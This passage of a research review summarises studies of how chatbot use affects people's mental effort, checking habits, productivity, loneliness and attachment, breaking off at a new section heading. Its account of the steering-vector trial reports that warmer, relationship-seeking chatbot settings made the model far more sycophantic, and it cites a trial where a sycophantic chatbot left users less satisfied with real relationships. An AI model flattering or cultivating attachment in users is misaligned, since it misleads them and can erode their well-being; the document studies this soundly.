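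Professional training doesn't prevent overreliance. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a business problem that the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The experiment shows that skilled people can miss a persuasive error in their own field, but not how often they encounter one, because the researchers designed the problem to produce such errors.

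People can also fail to benefit from a model that is right. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using their usual sources. Users must often have described the scenario incompletely or failed to recognise a correct suggestion, because accepting wrong answers cannot explain most of this gap. Newer models have surpassed the ones tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), but a better model would not necessarily solve either problem.

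Few experiments have measured mental effort directly. In one that did, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), 91 university students used either ChatGPT or Google search to research whether the nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe, then made a recommendation. Students who used ChatGPT reported a lower cognitive load but justified their recommendations less well. This makes sense because search engine users have to open and compare several pages, whereas a chatbot supplies a single summary. Checking that summary against its sources would probably have brought back much of the effort.

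### Time and the METR trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial of how AI affects working time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 software developers, who completed 246 real tasks on large projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

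In one experiment, software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, so checking accounted for a considerable part of the extra time, but not all of it.

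AI was probably less helpful to these developers than it would be to most, because they knew their projects so well that they often needed little assistance and they held the code to standards that were not always written down. A newcomer to the same project might have saved time, either because the AI could provide knowledge the newcomer lacked or because the newcomer would have accepted code that an expert would reject.

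A follow-up suggests that the slowdown did not last. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a larger METR trial that began in August 2025. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time among developers from the first trial and 4% less among new recruits, though both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they might have to do them unaided. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thinks the real saving was larger.

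AI coding tools have improved a lot since both trials, so neither figure is a good guide to how much time they save now. The gap between how fast the developers worked and how fast they thought they had worked is more likely to persist. That gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much effort AI saves or adds.

### Offloading and the MIT essay study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examines users' brain activity when a chatbot does much of their thinking. The researchers divided 54 people into three equal groups to write short essays in three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used no tools. Participants wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The researchers used these recordings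 to estimate how strongly activity in different brain regions was connected.

Brain connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had difficulty quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote without it showed weaker connectivity than people who had practised without tools. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that repeated offloading may build up a "cognitive debt", in which saving effort now weakens a person's thinking later.

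The evidence for a lasting effect is weak. Kovanović and Marrone (2025), education researchers writing in The Conversation, point out that by the fourth session the people without tools had already written three essays unaided, while the former ChatGPT users were doing so for the first time. Practice alone could explain the difference. Only nine people made each switch. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also criticise the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistent reporting of the results. Kosmyna and colleagues asked journalists not to describe the findings as brain damage or "brain rot".

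The difference in recall is easier to interpret, because people remember less of a text they did not compose, whether ChatGPT or a friend wrote it. Weaker connectivity during the task could simply mean that ChatGPT made the essay easier to write, which is what many people want from it. Neither result shows that the users became less capable.

Better evidence that AI use can harm learning comes from a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some students a standard GPT-4 chatbot during maths practice. These students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. Having a chatbot do the work defeats the purpose of practice, but this concern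 doesn't apply to tasks that people don't do to learn, such as reformatting a table.

### What users say about checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, report a survey of 1,503 Americans that Google and the Ad Council Research Institute conducted in May 2025. Of these, 70% thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does. Among the 890 who gave a relevant answer to an open question about checking the results, 75% reported checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never.

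The 75% covers very different habits. Only 13% of those who answered said they always check. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, and 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues note that people who wait for something suspicious could miss the errors that are hard to detect.

People who didn't check AI answers gave several reasons. Some used AI only for unimportant things, and some trusted it because it draws on the whole internet. Others used it to save time and felt that checking defeated the purpose. A few had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the answers.

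Other surveys seem to show much less checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because a person who checks one answer in five checks "sometimes", also relies on unverified output, and may not count as checking "regularly".

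Ryser and colleagues' survey suggests that people check answers more carefully when mistakes matter more. They surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 187 of whom used chatbots. About two-thirds of the users had noticed a hallucination, but 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, and 31% said they had lost a lot of trust. Some said they deliberately trusted a chatbot more when a mistake would not matter. One trusted it completely "if it's ok to be wrong" and 70–80% when the answer had to be correct.

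People also mean different things by checking. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Of the 96 useful comments, 46% described verification, and the rest described judging the answer by how it looked, for example whether it seemed illogical, too general or too long. Of the verification comments, 30% involved asking the same chatbot the question again or asking how confident it was. Students have good reason to doubt an answer that changes when they ask again, but the model may also repeat its mistake.

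### Reported and observed checking

People tend to look more careful in surveys than in experiments. Three-quarters of Google's respondents reported checking at least sometimes, but many of the BCG consultants accepted a wrong answer to a problem in their own field. AI errors also reach courts. Blanchard and colleagues cite a database by the researcher Damien Charlotin that by May 2026 listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving hallucinated material. Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file and can face penalties if they don't. The database cannot show what share of lawyers fail to check, because it omits filings in which someone caught the error in time.

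People may overstate how often they check AI output because they know they should, or they may sincerely count a quick read as a check. In general, people seem to judge their own performance poorly when they work with AI. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems using ChatGPT. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population working without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

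Experiments may also make people look more careless than they are. Someone doing an online task for a small payment has little reason to spend ten minutes checking a fact that doesn't affect them, but might check carefully before changing a medication. Researchers who plant errors also tend to choose convincing ones.

Questionnaires can still help identify who checks AI output more than others, even if people exaggerate how much they check. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) presents a 13-item questionnaire on people's tendency to verify AI output, learn how AI works and reflect on its use. The paper reports six studies with 1,341 participants in total. In the last study, people with higher scores verified AI output more often and in more varied ways, and judged more accurately whether a chatbot's claims were true.

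Doubting AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from false claims. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) in which discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes have similarly weak and mixed effects.

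### Effort, accountability and fatigue at work

Workers report that AI both reduces their mental effort and exhausts them. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least weekly and collected 936 examples of its use. Most reported that thinking took less effort with AI, with proportions ranging from 55% for evaluating ideas to 79% for understanding material. More of the remaining effort went into verifying output, fitting it into the work and overseeing the task.

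In the survey, workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more. This correlation does not establish the cause. Confidence in AI might make people careless, or people might trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought.

In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 software professionals at a large Danish software company a year after it began adopting AI. They identified five psychological costs: "accountability anxiety", a more intense mental and general workload, disruption to people's identity as skilled makers, loss of meaning and satisfaction, and distress about the future.

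In this account, accountability adds to the load because developers have to work out how AI-written code functions before taking responsibility for it, whereas they would understand code they had written themselves by the time it was finished. The company added to the pressure by appointing "AI ambassadors" to speed up adoption and setting expectations for AI use through a "maturity model", while leaving some rules about using AI unclear. Alami and colleagues found little opposition to AI itself, and light and heavy users alike experienced these burdens. The researchers recommend that companies recognise verification as real work. The study drew on 21 interviews at one company, so it can explain how such strain arises but not how common it is.

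*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, a Harvard Business Review article by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. It reports a BCG survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States, in which 14% of those who used AI at work said they had experienced it. They described symptoms including mental fog, headaches and difficulty concentrating.

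Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort and 12% more mental fatigue than those whose use required little. Those who used AI to take over routine tasks had burnout scores 15% lower. Self-reported productivity rose with the number of AI tools people used, up to three, and fell among those using four or more. People with brain fry also reported 39% more major errors, which would be worrying if tired people check less carefully.

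Brain fry is the researchers' own label and has no established diagnostic criteria. Survey respondents reported their symptoms, mistakes and AI use at the same time, so something else, such as too many deadlines, could explain both the fatigue and the heavy use of AI. BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

### How one tool can both reduce and add to effort

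The same chatbot can plausibly cause both effects, because producing an answer and checking it are separate tasks. Suppose a report takes an analyst three hours to write, and a chatbot gives her a draft in ten minutes. If she sends it after a quick read, she saves nearly all the effort but may pass on an error. If she spends two hours checking every figure, she still saves time, but she has replaced varied work with looking for the chatbot's mistakes. If her manager sees the faster drafts and asks for three reports a day, she has six hours of checking to do each day.

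The studies may appear to conflict largely because some users had more reason to check AI output than others. The students with the sunscreen question had no particular reason to check what ChatGPT told them, and they reported less load. The Danish developers were responsible for their code, and many found the work more intense. A user who avoids overload by not checking risks overreliance, although BCG's results suggest that someone can suffer both if long periods of oversight leave them too tired to notice mistakes.

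AI is likely to reduce mental effort most for people doing routine tasks in which errors are obvious or harmless. Developers in a field study cited by Alami and colleagues valued AI for monotonous, repetitive and structured work, though interacting with it could also add to their mental load. Checking AI output is probably hardest on people who are responsible for the result, receive more output than they can comfortably review, and cannot easily verify it.

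It is less clear whether expertise reduces the effort of checking. An expert can often spot at a glance an error that would take a beginner an hour to find. But experts also see more that needs correcting, as the developers in METR's first trial did when they rejected most of the AI's suggestions. A beginner may feel little load because they don't know what to look for, so low effort is not evidence that they are using the tool well.

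None of these studies tests the explanation directly. A researcher could give people the same chatbot and the same tasks, hold a random half of them responsible for mistakes, and measure everyone's effort, checking and errors over several weeks. If the explanation is right, the people held responsible should catch more errors and report more fatigue. The trial would also need to vary how often the chatbot is wrong, because people who check carefully when one answer in 20 is wrong may check less carefully when only one in 100 is.

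## Randomised trials of daily chatbot use

Researchers have also used randomised trials to study how chatbots affect mood, loneliness and relationships. Most teams asked people to talk to a chatbot every day for one to four weeks, and one asked regular users to stop. They compared chatbot use with very different things, including other chatbots, word games, texting a stranger and ordinary life, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Daily conversations made people lonelier in one trial and less lonely in another, and several trials found no detectable difference.

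Many of the trials report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is one point, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. An effect of 0.7 SD would move them to about the 76th. Few people would notice the smaller change in themselves, although it could add up across hundreds of millions of users.

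### Comparing one chatbot with another

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a trial in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three chatbot modes with three types of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. People talked about anything they liked, a set personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for) or a set impersonal topic (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

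Two versions of the paper describe the results differently. The March 2025 version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports several differences between conditions after adjusting for how long people talked. Voice users were slightly less lonely than text users (coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one) and less emotionally dependent. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. The abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

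The earlier account's adjustment for talking time is a good reason to prefer the later one. People assigned the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people assigned text, so the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. Comparing people who talked for the same amount of time therefore undoes part of the random assignment. Suppose only people who are already lonely would text a chatbot for ten minutes a day, while almost anyone would talk to an engaging voice for that long. Among ten-minute users, the text group would look lonelier than the voice group even if neither chatbot had affected anyone's loneliness.

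Both versions also report that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. In the March analysis, they were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. This is not a randomised result, because participants decided for themselves how long to continue past the required five minutes a day. Their average use ranged from one minute a day to almost 28. A breakup during the month, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT, and adjusting for their loneliness at the start would not account for that.

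The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Across all conditions, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the change of season could explain both declines.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but they can separate, as when someone keeps opening an app they no longer enjoy. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting separate when people use chatbots that try to befriend them.

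Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. A language model represents text as lists of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers before it picks the next token. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the model's own at a chosen layer. To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues used thousands of pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, for example because it included jokes, claimed feelings or showed personal interest in the user, and the other was impersonal. They trained the vector to make relationship-seeking replies more likely when added and less likely when subtracted.

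The result can be adjusted like a dial, from −1, where the model is cold and formal, through 0, where it behaves as usual, to +1, where it is most relationship-seeking. Written instructions to be warm or cold give less precise control, and users can override them by asking the chatbot to change its manner. In the researchers' tests, such requests moved instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale, but strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

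In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to one of five versions, to discuss either emotional topics or government policy, and to have a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier conversations. About 91% of those who began the conversations finished, and dropout did not differ between the versions.

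After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, because people came to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the others more so. They never found the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful.

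Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, a measure called separation distress. Ratings were six points higher on average with relationship-seeking versions. They rose by about two points a week across the trial as a whole, and faster with relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood by it. At the end of the trial, those with relationship-seeking versions were also about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

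Self-reports of sadness may mean little, so Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a second study, whose 1,506 participants talked to the chatbot in only one session. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. People were no more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking versions as a group than to relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot.

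The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their separation distress rose while their liking fell. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because about 68% of participants came to want the chatbot more and 41% came to like it less, so about 28% would show both changes by chance if wanting and liking were unrelated. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when they also discussed emotional topics instead of politics. Even then, sadness at the end of a series of paid conversations is much milder than being unable to cope without a chatbot.

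Four weeks of using relationship-seeking chatbots did not detectably improve people's mental or social health compared with using relationship-avoiding ones. The difference was 0.00 SD for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being combined) and 0.04 SD for social health (loneliness and social connectedness combined). The 0.04 SD difference was not statistically significant, and both estimates are precise enough to rule out more than a small average effect. Relationship-seeking chatbots did improve people's mood immediately after a conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

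People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy (0.06 SD). Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed emotional matters were no worse off, and those who discussed policy were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could have spent on something better for them. This suggestion again relies on comparing two studies, and people were not randomly assigned between them.

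The trial mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so its null result does not apply to chatbot use as a whole. Raising the warmth setting also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of settings. Some of the attachment could therefore be a response to flattery.

Appeal, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate relationship-seeking setting of about 0.5, and people liked the most effusive version less. Commercial models may be approaching that peak. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, on a scale of 1 to 10. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year, and the median model from 2025 matched a setting of 0.28 in the trial. The trend is based on one AI model's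 ratings of single replies to 100 test prompts, so it may not carry over to long conversations. Developers can also reverse it, as OpenAI briefly did with the cooler tone of ChatGPT-5.

### Comparing chatbot use with ordinary life

The largest trial to compare daily AI conversations with ordinary life is reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* by Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), three economists in France. They asked half of their participants to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The control group carried on as usual and could keep using AI in its normal way, according to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026). The trial therefore tests the effect of adding personal conversations.

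The added conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with their lives, more depressed in mood and more likely to eat dinner alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that there were 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group also spent less time in person with friends and family. Participants still found the conversations pleasant, so, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial, enjoyment was a poor predictor of the effect over a month.

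Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people slightly less inclined to go out or call someone. Before the trial, the team's analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), noted that daily conversations could help people work through their feelings and return to their relationships, or could keep them focused on their problems and replace human company. The results favour the second pair of explanations, but the researchers could not tell whether the focus on problems or the loss of human company contributed more, because they never saw the conversations.

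The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The researchers planned for 8,000 people to finish the trial and expected to detect an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations. If life satisfaction on a scale of 0 to 10 had a standard deviation of two points, that would be a change of 0.12 points. An effect can therefore be statistically significant in this trial and still be too small for most participants to notice.

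Dropout could also distort the results if, for example, contented people in the chatbot group tired of the task and left. Fréget and colleagues expected to lose a fifth of participants. They planned to base the main analysis on those who finished and to check the results with a method called Lee bounds. Suppose 82% of the control group finish but only 78% of the chatbot group do. The researchers remove about 5% of the control group's finishers so that the completion rates match. They do this once by removing the loneliest people and once by removing the least lonely. If the chatbot group is lonelier both times, uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the difference. In a pilot with 1,000 people, dropout did not differ between the groups.

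In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, a Stanford University trial, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, about half of them for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. For 84% of participants, productivity was the most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

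Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with the control group. People also reported more social support (0.10 SD) and more frequent in-person contact (0.18 SD), and they did not spend significantly less time working. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, the people who had given up AI for longer were still 0.16 SD less lonely.

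Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small practical exchanges that also keep people in touch. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT for a recipe instead of asking their mother. Participants' accounts offer some support for this. About 8% of comments from the 14-day group described turning to people for help or contact they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 9% mentioned having more time or fewer distractions. But 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

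The effect on loneliness is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, but the effect they found was a third of that and only just reached statistical significance. Participants also knew what they were giving up, and some may have made an effort to see people because they expected the break to be good for them.

Uneven dropout adds to the uncertainty. In the 14-day group 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, perhaps because the 14-day group stood to earn a bonus of $80 and the control group less than $6. The main analysis used all the data each person had provided and assumed that people who left would have resembled those who stayed and had similar known characteristics and earlier answers. A second analysis gave more weight to finishers who resembled the people who had left, and produced similar results. By a rough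 calculation, dropout would explain the whole effect only if the extra control participants who left had become about 0.7 SD less lonely than those who stayed. That seems unlikely, but a much smaller difference would make the result statistically insignificant.

The French and American trials tested different uses of AI, one mostly emotional and the other mostly practical, but in both, the group that used AI more was lonelier. Fréget and colleagues also found lower life satisfaction and worse mood with more AI use, while Zhao and colleagues found no change in mood or general well-being.

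### A stranger, a journal or a word game

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some texted a chatbot, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Lila Metko, summarising the study in the newsletter BrainPost, writes that the chatbot, Sam, had the qualities of an ideal supportive friend. Students in the two texting groups had to send at least one meaningful message a day, and the human pairs met in person at the start.

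Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. According to PsyPost, those who texted Sam ended the study just as lonely as those who kept the journal, although their negative moods eased right after they texted. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li thinks the chatbot may have fallen short because it gave students no chance to offer support in return.

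A simpler possible explanation is that a new student who meets a classmate and texts them for two weeks gains an acquaintance on the same campus, whom they might run into again. Students in the human group were also the most likely to keep texting after the study. The trial is therefore good evidence that an introduction to another student works better than a chatbot, but it does not isolate the effect of human conversation. One reassuring result is that two weeks with a highly supportive chatbot did not leave students lonelier than the journal did.

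*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing non-social word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and 85% completed the study. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (their sense of belonging and satisfaction with their social lives) or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support on days 7 and 14, but this difference had disappeared by day 21.

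With about 78 people left in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was roughly 0.45 SD or larger. It could easily have missed an effect on loneliness as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found. The trial is evidence against a large average harm or benefit from using Replika for three weeks, but it provides little evidence about smaller effects.

Guingrich and Graziano found more variation among individuals. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike thought it had a larger effect on their relationships. Most of these perceived effects were positive, so anthropomorphism may not be mainly a danger. However, seeing Replika as humanlike was not related to scores on a separate measure of social health. People who see a chatbot as humanlike may credit it with improving their relationships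 even if those relationships have not changed.

### Trials that found benefits

The best-known evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from a series of studies led by researchers at Harvard Business School. One experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured people's loneliness before and after a single session in which they talked to a companion chatbot, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the person did and more than the videos. People had underestimated how much the chatbot would help.

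In a further experiment, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness the most, a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect, and one that the researchers had told to be useless had no effect. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to users feeling heard and, to a lesser extent, to how well the chatbot handled the conversation.

In a week-long study, people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day, and their loneliness fell after the conversations. The 2024 paper describes a consistent reduction over the course of a week, while the version in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), more cautiously describes momentary reductions after use. A person who feels less lonely at the end of each conversation might be just as lonely again the next morning. If the reductions were only momentary,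 the results fit well with the trials that found improved mood after each session but no benefit after several weeks.

Some benefits last longer than a conversation. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested overit, an app that holds one structured conversation of about 20 minutes. The researchers designed the app to challenge users because language models tend to agree with them. It first asks about the breakup and looks for a damaging belief, such as that the user is not good enough for anyone. It then examines the evidence for that belief, suggests other ways of seeing the breakup and helps the user put into words what has changed. One call to the AI model writes each reply, while a second checks whether the conversation has reached its goals.

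About half of the 254 adults in the trial used the app, while the control group only completed surveys. After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among app users and 3.7 points in the control group, a difference of 0.70 SD. After about a month, the difference had shrunk to 0.26 SD because the control group had kept recovering, not because the app users had relapsed. Talking to the app may therefore have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

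The week-one effect is large for a single conversation, but Menzel and colleagues warn that small trials with inactive control groups tend to exaggerate effects. The control group only filled in surveys, so the trial cannot show whether the app's method helped or whether writing to a friend would have worked as well. App users also saw a "breakup recovery score", which may have influenced their later answers. A third of participants did not complete the one-week survey, though dropout was similar in both groups. The breakups had happened 18 months earlier on average, and almost a third of participants were already in a new relationship, so the trial provides little evidence about people in the first weeks after a separation.

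One longer trial, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), followed students at several institutions over a semester. Some used an AI tool for well-being. Loneliness fell in both groups as students settled in, but it fell more among those with the tool, who also gained more in resilience and in calm, positive feelings. This suggests that regular use of AI for emotional purposes does not always leave people lonelier.

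### Why the results differ

The table sets out the trials that measured loneliness. For Kirk and colleagues, the result is for social health, which includes loneliness.

| Trial | Comparison | Length | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Different forms of ChatGPT and types of conversation | 28 days | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer and colder versions of one chatbot | 4 weeks | No significant difference |
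| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversations or life as usual | 28 days | Higher with the conversations |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | 14 days | Lower after 14 days without AI (0.10 SD) |
| Li and colleagues | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | 14 days | Lower only with the fellow student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 21 days | No significant difference |
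| De Freitas and colleagues | Companion chatbot, person, videos or nothing | One session | Lower straight after the chatbot or the person |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | AI well-being tool or control group | One semester | Fell more steeply with the tool |

The choice of comparison explains some of the pattern. A chatbot can be better than sitting alone for 15 minutes and worse than getting to know a fellow student, so De Freitas and colleagues and Li and colleagues could both be right. Trials that compare chatbots only with each other can still show harm from a particular design. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which people who used a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social contacts than people who used a neutral one.

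Researchers usually find an improvement when they ask people how they feel at the end of a conversation. When they ask about life in general after several weeks, they mostly find no change or a small harm. But a trial's length alone does not determine the result, because the semester-long trial found a benefit.

The purpose of the conversation may explain that exception. The breakup app and the students' well-being tool both had a specific therapeutic or preventive aim. In the French trial, people talked about personal matters with whichever general tool they liked, and the task did nothing to discourage them from going over the same grievance every evening. None of these trials randomly compared a structured tool with open-ended emotional conversation, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

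The participants also differed. First-semester students have left their old friends and are surrounded by potential new ones, which may make an introduction to a classmate unusually valuable. Most adults in the British and French samples had settled lives, and many would never have chosen to discuss their feelings with a chatbot. For them, a compulsory daily conversation about personal problems could be a chore or an unwelcome reminder of those problems. Someone who opens a chatbot at night because nobody else is awake may get relief that a scheduled session cannot offer.

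Assigned use can also understate harm. People in these trials mostly talked for five to 15 minutes a day, which cannot show what happens to someone who chooses to talk for four hours. Zhao and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by studying people who already relied on ChatGPT, and found that giving it up reduced loneliness more among those who had had accounts for longer. But they admitted only people willing to go without AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone too attached to a chatbot to accept the offer, the group for whom emotional dependence is the greatest concern.

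## Surveys that follow users over months

Most of the randomised trials lasted a month or less. Surveys that return to the same people can follow ordinary use for a year.

Suppose Tom is shy, often lonely and a heavy chatbot user. If researchers question him every four months, they can check whether he is lonelier than usual after using the chatbot more than usual. Lifelong shyness cannot explain the result, because they are comparing Tom with himself. They can also check whether he uses the chatbot more after an unusually lonely few months. A simpler method compares different people who started out equally lonely, but other differences between them may distort the result.

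Chatbot use that comes before a harm may still not have caused it. If Tom starts confiding in a chatbot as his relationship begins to fail and reports feeling lonely after the breakup, the failing relationship may have caused both. Surveys four months apart can also miss an effect that fades within a week.

### Which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use

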